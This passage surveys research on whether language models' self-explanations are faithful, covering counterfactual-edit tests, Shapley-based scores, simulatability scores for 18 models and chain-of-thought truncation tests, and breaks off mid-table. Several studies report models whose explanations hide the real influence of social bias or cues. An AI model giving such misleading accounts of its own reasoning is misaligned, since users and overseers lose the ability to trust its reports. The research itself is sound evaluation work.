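The smallest models' low scores may have little to do with their ability to explain their decisions. With the plain prompt, Llama 1B changed about half of the text of each review, yet its verdict changed only 3% of the time. Perhaps it gives most reviews the same label whatever they say, so hardly any edit could succeed, or perhaps many of its edits were unusable. On e-SNLI, where the answer is yes or no, chance could instead inflate the scores. A model that answered arbitrarily would change its answer after about half of all edits, so Qwen 1.5B's 51% could mean very little. Pruning may also have damaged the 1B and 3B Llama models, but it is unlikely to explain the whole trend because scores rise similarly with size in Qwen.

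Models of different sizes also edited different parts of the text. In both datasets, human annotators had marked the passages that justify the correct label, and Kalyvas and colleagues calculated what share of each model's changes fell inside those passages. The share rose with size from 0.298 to 0.585 for Qwen on films and from 0.257 to 0.505 for Llama on e-SNLI, and it rose clearly in the other two comparisons. Larger models also left slightly more of the text unchanged, so more rewriting doesn't explain the rise. The content of the explanations therefore does differ between models in the same family, and larger models' explanations look more like a person's. That makes them more plausible, but a model could edit the passages a person would pick and still have relied on others for its decision.

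The rationale-guided prompt shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. It gave the best overlap with human evidence in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that it made the explanations less faithful, but their figures support this only in part. Its average flip rate was 63%, compared with 65% for chat history and 62% for the plain prompt. The drop is clearer in the three largest Qwen models, which did worse with it than with the plain prompt on both tasks. For Qwen 72B on films, the flip rate fell from 94% to 83%. When these models could change only the words they had named, the changes sometimes did not flip the answer.

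### Self-knowledge or good editing

Kalyvas and colleagues caution that the counterfactuals a model writes don't give direct access to its reasoning. Their prompts show why, since the plain film prompt never tells the model that it was the classifier. It says only that a paragraph "was classified as" negative and asks for changes so that "the classifier" would call it positive. The e-SNLI prompt doesn't ask about a prediction, only for a paragraph from which the given statement does or doesn't follow.

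A person who had never used the model could do either task. Changing "dull" to "engaging" would persuade any competent reader or language model that the reviewer liked the film. Larger models generally write and judge better, so flip rates would rise with size even if no model had any information about itself. Madsen and colleagues similarly argue that a language model that imitates people well enough when classifying and editing will pass the test without any model of itself.

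Two results suggest that this is most of what happens. Keeping the original answer in the conversation, which lets the model see that the answer was its own, raised the average flip rate by only about four points. And Madsen and colleagues found that asking Llama 2 70B how "a human" would classify the text, instead of how "you" would, made little difference.

A direct control would be to try one sibling's edits on another. Suppose a 7B and a 72B model agree about 100 reviews, and each writes an edit to reverse the verdict on every one. With invented numbers, the results might be:

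| | Verdicts reversed in the 7B | Verdicts reversed in the 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Edits by the 7B | 74 | 72 |
| Edits by the 72B | 91 | 88 |

The larger model is better at editing than the 7B, but it doesn't know itself better. Its edits score 88 on itself and 91 on the 7B, while the 7B's edits score 74 on itself and 72 on the larger model. With self-knowledge, each model's edits would work especially well on the model that wrote them. We can measure this by subtracting the sum of the two cross-tests from the sum of the two self-tests, which gives (74 + 88) − (72 + 91), or −1. If the cross-test scores had been 50 and 60, the difference would have been 52, and each model would have been exploiting something specific to itself. Kalyvas and colleagues tested each model's edits only on the model that wrote them, so their results can't distinguish self-knowledge from better editing.

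### Edits that overshoot or fall short

An edit can also reverse the answer without revealing much about what decided it. In an example from Kalyvas and colleagues, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". The new version gets a positive verdict, but it doesn't show whether fixing one complaint would have been enough. With free text, it is hard to find the smallest change that would reverse the answer.

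Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, used cases simple enough to list in full. In one task, the model judges from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. There are 80 ages and 24 levels of education, making 1,920 possible people. The researchers recorded the model's answer for every one, so for any person they could find the most similar person who gets the opposite answer.

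An edit's distance is the average change across the features, with each change measured as a fraction of that feature's range. Ages run from 17 to 96, so making someone ten years older without changing their education is a distance of (10/79 + 0)/2, or 0.06. An edit's excess distance is how much further it goes than the smallest change that would have worked.

When Mayne and colleagues asked only for an edit that would reverse the answer, OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three tasks. But its edits were larger than necessary, with an average excess distance of 0.16 on incomes (equivalent to about 25 unnecessary years of age), 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When asked to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest one available 46% of the time. That house had four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet.

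When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change and explained how they would measure it, the models often made edits too small to change their answers. Across the seven models, average success on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the failed edits. The models with extended reasoning could calculate the distances almost perfectly. Unstable answers weren't the main problem either, since 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits on incomes still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. They also read 30 reasoning samples from a 70B model trained to reason before answering. The model calculated distances correctly but often referred to the classifier as a separate system whose boundary it couldn't check. Telling it to predict its own answers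 raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

The seven models don't form a size series, and Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between general ability and success. Their results are compatible with the high flip rates of larger Llama and Qwen models, because a model editing a film review can change much more than it needs to. But they suggest that a flip rate near 90% would fall sharply if the edits had to be as small as possible. These data don't show whether the larger models would then keep their lead.

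### Checking explanations against computed attributions

Researchers can also calculate how much each word influenced the answer and compare the explanation with that, instead of testing the model's edits. Parcalabescu and Frank do this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. They treat the input words as the players and the probability of the model's answer as the result.

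Suppose a model reads "not good" and gives "negative" a probability of 90%. With only "not" visible it gives 60%, with only "good" 10%, and with neither 50%. Adding "not" raises the probability by 10 points when "good" is hidden and by 80 points when it is visible, so the Shapley value of "not" is the average, 45 points. Adding "good" lowers the probability by 40 points when "not" is hidden and raises it by 30 when it is visible, so its Shapley value is −5 points. The two values add up to 40 points, the difference between 50% and 90%. The number of combinations doubles with each extra word, so for real inputs the researchers test only a sample.

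Their measure, CC-SHAP, calculates these values once for the answer and again for each word of the explanation as the model generates it. It turns the values into shares, averages the explanation's shares, and takes the cosine similarity between the two sets. A score of 1 means each input word had the same relative influence on the explanation as on the answer, and 0 means the two sets are unrelated. In the example, the shares for the answer are 0.9 for "not" and −0.1 for "good". If the shares for the explanation were 0.2 and 0.8, the score would be 0.13.

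Parcalabescu and Frank tested two sizes each of Llama 2 and Falcon. The scores below are for the chat versions, which explained their answers after giving them. The tasks are e-SNLI, ComVE, and working out what a pronoun refers to.

| Model | e-SNLI | Pronouns | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.13 | 0.10 | −0.03 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Falcon 40B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

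The larger Llama scored higher on all three tasks, though two of the margins were small, while the larger Falcon scored higher on only one. With 100 examples per task, Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that they could neither detect nor rule out a relation with size. All the scores are low, partly because CC-SHAP measures which input words influenced the writing of the explanation, not what the explanation says about them. A model could cite the right word and still score low if the phrasing of its explanation depended mostly on other words.

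*Do LLMs Lie About What They Use?* (2025) introduced TELLME, a benchmark that checks the claims in a model's explanation. It extends insertion tests from a few planted features to any part of the input, and scores explanations by the standard expected of attribution methods. Across several open models, larger ones answered more accurately, but neither size nor model family consistently predicted how truthful the explanations were.

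The tests measure different abilities, which may partly explain why these findings seem to contradict the steep rise that Kalyvas and colleagues found. Reversing a verdict requires good writing and sound judgement, which improve with size. A comparison with computed attributions does not directly test either. The studies also covered different ranges of size. Most of the rise in flip rates on films came below 8B, but Parcalabescu and Frank tested no chat model smaller than 7B, and their two Llama models differ in size by less than a factor of two.

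Single words may also be too small a unit. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) compare the concepts that a model's explanation implies were influential with those that actually influenced its answer. On a task designed to reveal social bias, they found explanations that hid the bias's influence, and on medical questions they found misleading claims about which evidence had affected the answer. A list of individual words could miss such an influence if it is spread over several phrases.

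### Whether siblings name the same words

The overlap with human-marked evidence shows that larger and smaller siblings edit different words on average. It doesn't measure how often two siblings pick the same words in the same text, which Kalyvas and colleagues do not report. Differences between siblings may be justified, since the attributions that Rai and colleagues computed for Llama 2 often ranked different words highest for different sizes.

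Measuring the agreement would require a baseline, because a single model doesn't always explain the same decision the same way. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether two database records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops, and score how much each field mattered. They asked in three ways: directly, with step-by-step reasoning, and with worked examples. They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of fields in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

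For Llama 3.1 8B, the average rank correlation over ten datasets was 0.29 between the direct prompt and step-by-step reasoning, and 0.66 between step-by-step reasoning and worked examples. Ignoring ties, the rankings agreed on about 65% and 83% of pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent, with averages between 0.31 and 0.37. If the rankings from an 8B and a 70B model had a correlation of 0.3, the difference might therefore have nothing to do with size. A fair comparison would use the same prompt for both models and report how much each model's ranking changes when the prompt is reworded.

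### Training models to name the right word

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried to improve these explanations. They used the 7B and 13B versions of Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned Llama 2. For each text, they masked one word at a time and found the word whose masking most reduced the probability of the model's answer. They then built example explanations in all three styles, by naming that word, masking it, or replacing it with one that favoured another answer. They trained an adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model, on 50,000 of these examples.

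The table shows how often a one-word explanation changed the model's answer, before and after training. The texts are tweets to judge as positive or negative, sentence pairs, and news items to sort by topic.

| Request and task | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word, tweets | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Name the word, sentence pairs | 19.9% | 45.7% | 17.7% | 29.9% |
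| Name the word, news | 24.8% | 19.9% | 18.5% | 28.1% |
| Mask the word, tweets | 10.2% | 27.1% | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Mask the word, sentence pairs | 24.4% | 35.5% | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| Mask the word, news | 23.7% | 32.3% | 14.9% | 26.5% |
| Replace the word, tweets | 17.3% | 24.1% | 30.3% | 59.5% |
| Replace the word, sentence pairs | 7.6% | 17.0% | 24.3% | 19.2% |
| Replace the word, news | 8.7% | 24.9% | 4.9% | 41.7% |

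Training helped in 15 of the 18 cases. Size made no consistent difference. The 13B model beat the 7B in five of the nine comparisons before training and in four afterwards. In all three tasks, the trained 13B model was better than the trained 7B at replacing words but worse at masking them.

A model can name the most influential word and still score low on this test, because often no single word decides the answer. On tweets, masking the word that Doi and colleagues had calculated to be most influential changed the answer only 34% of the time for the 7B model and 30% for the 13B. Those are the best possible scores, and the trained models' 30.0% and 25.5% are quite close to them. The best possible score also differs between models in the same family, so a larger model whose answers depend less on any one word will score lower even if it names the right word equally often.

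Doi and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers to the tasks, without explanations. This improved the explanations little and often made them worse, so practice at the task doesn't account for the gains from training on explanations. Some of those gains carried over to requests the models had not been trained on. After being trained to name influential words in tweets, the 13B model also got better at masking and replacing them, and its word-naming scores rose by 7 points on sentence pairs and 4 points on news.

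Even so, the models may have learned which words tend to matter in general. The words that the 13B model most often named correctly after training on tweets included "not", "hate", "love" and "bad", which someone who knew nothing about the model would also guess. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises a related concern about training models to predict whether a given change to the input would alter their answer. If a much stronger model supplies the training data, any improvement may come from imitating that model. Doi and colleagues avoided this by calculating the influential words from each model's own behaviour. Training the 7B model on the words that influenced the 13B model would show how much the source of the training data matters.

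## Tests of whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model

A faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company, and explained that the strongest sign was how recently she had joined. It then predicted that a similar employee, who had been at her company for three to five years and had a higher degree, would stay. Five other models read GPT-5.2's explanation of the first case, and all five correctly predicted its answer in the second.

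Researchers call an explanation's usefulness for predicting a model *simulatability*, because the observer uses the explanation to simulate the model. Tests of simulatability don't look for particular words, so an explanation can get credit for stating a general rule or an exception to one. Harry Mayne, who led the study of decision boundaries described above, also led a study of simulatability, and its results are more favourable to the models.

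Each question has two possible answers and comes from one of seven public datasets. Five datasets describe real people, with questions about heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, and whether a bank's customer accepted an offer. The sixth contains synthetic employee records. The seventh, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. The researchers grouped numbers such as ages into bands, then paired each case with another from the same table that differed in at most two features. The dilemmas have no fixed features, so the researchers paired scenarios involving the same kinds of characters. They used 1,000 pairs from each dataset, or 7,000 in all.

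Taking both cases from the same table avoids the nonsensical cases that random insertions can produce and keeps the second case close to the first. If the two are too far apart, a reader can't predict the model's second answer without information that no explanation of the first would include. For example, a model might explain that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. That doesn't tell a reader whether the model will say a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill.

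For each pair, the model under test answers the first case and explains its answer. Another model, the predictor, reads both cases and the first answer, and predicts the second answer. It then predicts again after reading the explanation. Finally, the model under test answers the second case, which shows whether each prediction was right. Mayne and colleagues averaged the results over five predictors: gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash from Google, and Qwen3-32B.

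### Counting the errors that an explanation removes

The simplest score would be the rise in the predictors' accuracy. But if they already predict one model well from its answers alone, its explanations have less room to help. The study therefore uses *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG), which divides the rise by the largest rise possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

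If explanations raise predictors' accuracy from 80% to 87%, they remove 7 of every 20 errors, so NSG is 35%. A rise half as large, from 90% to 93.5%, also gives 35%, because it removes 3.5 of every 10 errors. NSG is 100% if predictors are always right with the explanation, and negative if explanations make their predictions worse.

The choice of score can change how models in a family rank. Among OpenAI's models, explanations from the smallest, GPT-5 nano, raised an observer's prediction accuracy by 10.0 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for GPT-5.2. But nano's answers were harder to predict without explanations, so its explanations removed a smaller share of the errors (an NSG of 32.8%, against 34.7% for GPT-5.2).

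Normalization can also distort comparisons. When accuracy without the explanation is close to 100%, a few predictions can change the score a lot. The formula also treats every remaining error as preventable by a good explanation, which is wrong if the model answers inconsistently.

The score also depends on who is predicting. Without an explanation, the predictors expected the model's answer to change too often, wrongly predicting a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same. Explanations cut this to between 12% and 20%, so part of their benefit came from correcting the predictors' bias. Stronger predictors had less to correct. Averaged over all the models under test, explanations raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 76.9% (an NSG of 34%) and Gemini 3 Flash's from 79.4% to 84.2% (an NSG of 23%). The five predictors largely agreed on how to rank the 18 models, with a coefficient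 of 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings, so comparisons between models in the same family are more dependable than the scores themselves.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also found that explanations helped a weaker predictor about twice as much as a stronger one. They had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers too. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The study tested self-explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B, so it can't show an effect of size within a family.

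The kind of text the predictor sees also affects its accuracy. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the same two researchers tested three 7B or 8B models from different families on questions about short passages. Explanations written after the answer raised the predictor's accuracy by 3 to 4 points, while step-by-step reasoning written beforehand raised it by 18 to 24. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for the Qwen 3 models, where the explanations shown to the user helped more than the longer reasoning behind them. Comparisons between model sizes should therefore use the same kind of text throughout.

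### The scores of 18 models

| Model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | NSG (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% (9.1–13.0) |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 66.2% | 71.5% | 15.8% (13.6–17.8) |
| Qwen 3 4B | 69.3% | 76.7% | 24.2% (21.8–26.3) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2% | 80.3% | 29.2% (26.7–31.5) |
| Qwen 3 14B | 72.9% | 82.1% | 33.9% (31.6–36.1) |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% (33.5–37.7) |
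| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% (15.4–19.5) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% (34.3–39.0) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.6% | 81.2% | 33.7% (31.1–36.4) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% (32.6–37.4) |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% (30.5–35.3) |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.4% | 81.8% | 34.3% (32.0–36.8) |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% (32.3–37.2) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% (24.3–29.5) |
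| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.5% | 81.8% | 33.8% (31.2–36.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% (25.6–30.8) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% (28.1–33.5) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% (26.1–30.7) |

Every model's explanations helped the observer predict it. In Qwen 3, NSG rises at every step, although the last step, from 14B to 32B, is small enough to be chance. Gemma 3's score doubles between 1B and 4B and then stays flat, so the upward trend that Mayne and colleagues report depends entirely on the 1B model. The closed families show no clear trend. The three GPT-5 models score about the same, Claude's middle model does best, and Gemini 3 Flash scores slightly higher than the larger Pro.

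Accuracy and faithfulness rose together in the insertion tests, but they don't here. On the six datasets with known correct answers, accuracy in the Qwen 3 family peaks at 62.3% with the 8B model and falls to 55.1% with the 32B, while NSG keeps rising. Gemma 3 4B has the highest NSG of all 18 models but gets only 52.6% of the answers right. A model can therefore give a wrong answer, about heart disease for example, and still explain accurately how it reached that answer.

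Qwen 3 0.6B probably scored low because it gives almost every case in a dataset the same answer. Always predicting that answer would usually have been right, yet the five predictors averaged only 65.7%, presumably because they treated the details of each case as relevant. A faithful explanation would have made clear that the details hardly mattered, but the explanations the model wrote raised the predictors' accuracy by less than four points.

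Because the 0.6B model rarely changes its answer, its rank depends on the baseline. In a further test on the Qwen 3 family, the baseline predictors saw only the second case, without the model's answer to the first. Against this baseline, seeing the first answer and its explanation together helped most for the 0.6B model, since its first answer is such a good guide to its second. The standard baseline is better for judging explanations because it subtracts what predictors learn from the first answer alone.

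NSG also varied widely by subject. Across the 18 models, it averaged 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the self-driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, all four Gemma 3 models, including the largest, and the two smallest Qwen 3 models scored below zero. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, which means that reading its explanations increased the predictors' errors by almost a third.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

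Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors read it and then get the second case wrong.

| Family | Smallest model tested | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 15.1% (0.6B) | 7.4% (32B) |
| Gemma 3 | 12.9% (1B) | 6.2% (27B) |
| GPT-5 | 8.4% (nano) | 7.7% (GPT-5.2) |
| Claude 4.5 | 8.8% (Haiku) | 6.4% (Opus) |
| Gemini 3 | 5.8% (Flash) | 7.8% (Pro) |

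In the two open families, the largest model's explanations mislead about half as often as the smallest model's. The gap between sizes is smaller in the closed families, and in Gemini 3 the larger model's explanations mislead more often.

In one example, a version of the trolley problem, a self-driving car can either continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside the car, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

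In both versions, the models chose the option that kills the men. A preference for saving women would predict both choices, and neither explanation mentions such a preference. But each model answered each version only once, so the switch might also have been due to chance. Across the study, hidden social preferences don't seem to be the main source of misleading explanations. On the income questions, explanations were misleading more often when the second person differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. The models seem to have had more trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts.

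### When the model itself is inconsistent

Nobody can perfectly predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. To see how much this matters, Mayne and colleagues had Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B answer the second cases many times. They then calculated the score of an *oracle*, an imaginary predictor that always predicts the model's most common answer to each question. Its NSG would be 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, and it would be right about 93.6% and 97.4% of the time, respectively.

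The two models' actual scores are almost equal, at 35.6% and 34.9%, but Qwen's is a larger share of what was achievable, at 46% compared with Gemma's 38%. The oracle would be wrong about 6.4% of the time on Qwen3-32B because the model had given an unusual answer. If the five predictors expected the usual answer in those cases, their errors would count against the explanation. Such cases could make up much of the 7.4% of Qwen3-32B's explanations that were counted as highly misleading.

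If small models are less consistent, their NSG will be lower even if they explain themselves equally well. Across the Qwen 3 family, the researchers put the loss from inconsistency at 5 to 15%. Suppose these are percentage points of accuracy, which fits the 32B model's 6.4, and that the 0.6B model is the worst case. The oracle would then be right 85% of the time, and its NSG would be (85 − 65.7)/(100 − 65.7), or 56%. The 0.6B model's actual score of 11.0% would be about a fifth of that, still far below the 46% for the 32B. Inconsistency may therefore exaggerate the effect of size in Qwen 3, but it doesn't account for all of it.

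A faithful model could in principle report when its choice is arbitrary. GPT-5.2 did so in one dilemma where five people would die either way, writing that it was choosing only because it had to. The test can't give credit for such an explanation, because it records only one answer per case and so can't show whether the choice was arbitrary.

### How far up the effect of size goes

Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly, but that size stops mattering past a modest threshold of capability. The flat scores of the larger Gemma models fit this explanation, as do the closed models' scores if all of those models are above the threshold. The threshold can't be a fixed number of parameters, because Gemma 3 had levelled off by 4B, while Qwen 3 scores only 24.2% at that size and kept improving until at least 14B.

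Training could account for some of this difference. The researchers also tested the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3, whose developers released copies saved at successive stages of training. At both sizes, NSG generally rose during the later tuning into an assistant, so two models in the same family may score differently because they were tuned differently.

The plateau may also come from the test. Predictors given an explanation reach between 79% and 83% accuracy for every model except Gemma 3 1B and the three smallest Qwen models. The oracle shows that someone who knows all of a model's usual answers can predict more accurately, but a few paragraphs about one case can't contain all of those answers. For example, a predictor can't tell from an explanation that cites an employee's short service how much overtime would outweigh longer service. If one explanation can't raise these predictors'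 accuracy much above 80%, the test could not detect further improvement in larger models.

A higher NSG also does not have to come from self-knowledge. Explanations written by other models that had given the same answer helped nearly as much, so most of the benefit could come from common sense.

### Cases where common sense is less help

Results from tests with other kinds of cases are less encouraging. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) compared Qwen 3 models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters. They added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. A predictor read the reasoning the model wrote before answering and predicted what the model would have answered without the cue.

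The G-mean score is the square root of the product of the predictor's hit rate and its rate of correct rejections. If the predictor spotted 12.5% of the answers that a cue had changed, and correctly identified 98% of the others as unchanged, the score would be √(0.125 × 0.98), or 35%. The 4B and 235B models both scored 35%. The 30B model acknowledged the influence of cues more often than the 235B model did, but also claimed it more often when there was none.

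This doesn't directly contradict the rise that Mayne and colleagues found. The series starts at 4B, so it leaves out the weakest models, and its two larger models use only about 3 billion and 22 billion of their parameters on each token. The test also examines reasoning written before the answer, and an influence that a model might omit because it isn't a respectable reason for an answer. A model that describes its use of medical facts well may still not mention that it deferred to a professor.

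Hase and Potts then trained the models to write reasoning that a predictor could use to work out their answers. On cues absent from the training, the 235B model rose to 70% and the 4B model to 61%. The larger model had shown no advantage before training, so it gained more from it.

In *Would this change your answer?*, untrained explanations by Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B did not help five predictors work out which edits would change the models' unexpected behaviour. The researchers looked for such behaviour in realistic conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a short computer function in 26 of 30 attempts when its two inputs were named "max" and "min", but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

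The researchers suggest that the choice of tasks may explain why their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues. When a model judges a patient, the plausible reasons are often the true ones. The conversations were chosen because the causes of the behaviour in them were harder to guess, and a model nearly fifty times larger did no better on them. This is only weak evidence about the effect of size, because the two models come from different releases.

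### Changing one concept at a time

Matton and colleagues found that an older model gave more faithful explanations than two more advanced ones. They removed or changed one concept in a question, for instance by swapping two people's genders, and measured how far the model's answers shifted over 50 attempts. They correlated the size of the shift with how often the model's explanations treated that concept as a reason. No observer had to predict the model's answers. On questions designed to reveal social bias, the correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On medical exam questions, the correlations were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively.

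These three models do not form a size series, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o belong to different generations, OpenAI has not published the parameter count of either, and Claude comes from another company. The differences between them are also uncertain, because each task had only 30 questions. On the bias questions, the 90% interval runs from 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o.

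Mayne and colleagues object that changing one concept at a time misses how concepts interact and can produce impossible cases. When they applied the method to the breast cancer data, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. But when two features are changed and the prediction is wrong, researchers can't tell which of the two the explanation misrepresented. Matton and colleagues can identify the misrepresented concept, which helps explain why GPT-4o scored lower.

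One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man checks the oven, and the model has to say who is "generally incompetent". Both GPT models usually answered that this was impossible to determine. In their explanations, they always discussed what the men were doing and almost never mentioned the men's wealth. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, both models often picked the man who had asked for help.

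For GPT-4o, wealth had an effect of 0.64 on the answers and the men's tasks only 0.03. For GPT-3.5, the effects were 0.28 and 0.37, so the tasks it cited did influence its answers. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 for faithfulness on this question and GPT-4o scored −0.34, mainly because GPT-4o decided differently but gave much the same explanation. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the models to avoid judgements about social groups, and that this influence was stronger in GPT-4o.

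## Whether larger models rely less on the reasoning they write

Tests of causal faithfulness check whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes beforehand, known as a chain of thought, whereas the tests described so far check the content of an explanation against the model's behaviour. Early studies found that causal faithfulness often fell as models got larger.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed several tests that are still in use. They gave a 175B Anthropic model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of its reasoning for each question, with an average length of four sentences. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. In another, they replaced one sentence with a version containing a mistake and let the model continue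 from there.

One algebra question states that 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and that 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly answered that 7.2% of all Huhulians own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model used the wrong figure to calculate 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%.

The scores below are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the researchers cut or corrupted the reasoning.

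| Questions | Reasoning cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
| Completing a passage | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71%, 66% |
| Easier school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

On the logic questions, the reasoning changed many answers but hardly improved accuracy, so a model can depend on its reasoning without benefiting from it. On all eight sets, adding mistakes to the reasoning changed more answers than cutting it did. Some of that difference may be chance, because the model wrote the rest of its reasoning afresh after each mistake, but the model may also have followed wrong steps that it didn't need. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates the question of whether a model needs its reasoning from the question of whether wrong reasoning constrains what the model writes next.

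Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. This didn't improve accuracy, so the extra computation that longer text allows can't by itself explain why reasoning helps. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which suggests that the choice of words didn't encode useful information beyond their ordinary meaning.

To compare sizes, the researchers used a test that needed less compute. They removed all the reasoning and counted how often the model still gave the same answer. The models ranged from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On seven of the eight sets, the 13B model changed its answer more often than the 175B model, and on six it did so more often than any other size. Models smaller than 13B gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, and the researchers suspect these models couldn't yet use it. On addition problems, the answers with and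 without reasoning matched more often as the models grew and as the sums got easier.

Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. They had expected this, since a model that can reach the answer without written reasoning has little need to rely on it. But they note that reasoning a model writes after reaching its conclusion may still be faithful.

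### The objection that the test measures ability

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the size comparison on three families of open models: Llama 2 (7 billion to 70 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 with the related FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion), and a version of Pythia tuned on human preferences (70 million to 2.8 billion).

The results only partly matched the earlier ones. Between Llama 2 7B and 70B, the share of unchanged answers rose on five of the eight sets, for example from 76% to 92% on the easier science questions. On algebra it fell from 46% to 39%, and reasoning raised the 70B model's accuracy from 26% to 35% but did not improve the 7B model's. FLAN-T5 showed no trend by itself. The Pythia models whose answers changed most often were in the middle of the size range, as in the Anthropic series, but they had around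 1B parameters instead of 13B. The Pythia models mostly did no better than guessing.

This test can give misleading results. The smallest Pythia model gave the same answer with and without reasoning almost every time, which the test counts as extreme unfaithfulness, but the model was choosing the same letter whatever the question. On a set where the correct option happened to be A throughout, it scored 100% without reasoning, and its accuracy fell to 26% when the researchers shuffled the options.

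Bentham and colleagues therefore measured how often each model, answering without reasoning, chose the same letter after the options had been shuffled. They divided the original score by this figure:

normalized unfaithfulness = share of answers unchanged by reasoning / share of letters unchanged by shuffling

A model that always picks A scores 1/1, or 1, because neither reasoning nor reordering the options changes its answer. A model that knows the answers still picks the correct option after the options are reordered, so with four options it keeps the same letter only about a quarter of the time. If reasoning leaves 90% of its answers unchanged, it scores 0.9/0.25, or 3.6. The correction therefore makes small, biased models look much less unfaithful compared with large ones.

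Normalizing also ties the score closely to accuracy. Differences in accuracy accounted for 74% of the variance in the normalized scores, compared with 2.5% for the original ones. Part of that link comes from the formula, since a more accurate model keeps the same letter less often and its score is therefore divided by a smaller number. But the link was even stronger (86%) when the researchers skipped the division and instead put the options in a different order for the answers with and without reasoning. The table shows this version for the harder science questions.

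| Model | Same answer, same order of options | Same answer, different order | Accuracy with reasoning, different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 99.6% | 23.0% | 26.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.6% | 52.1% | 54.4% |
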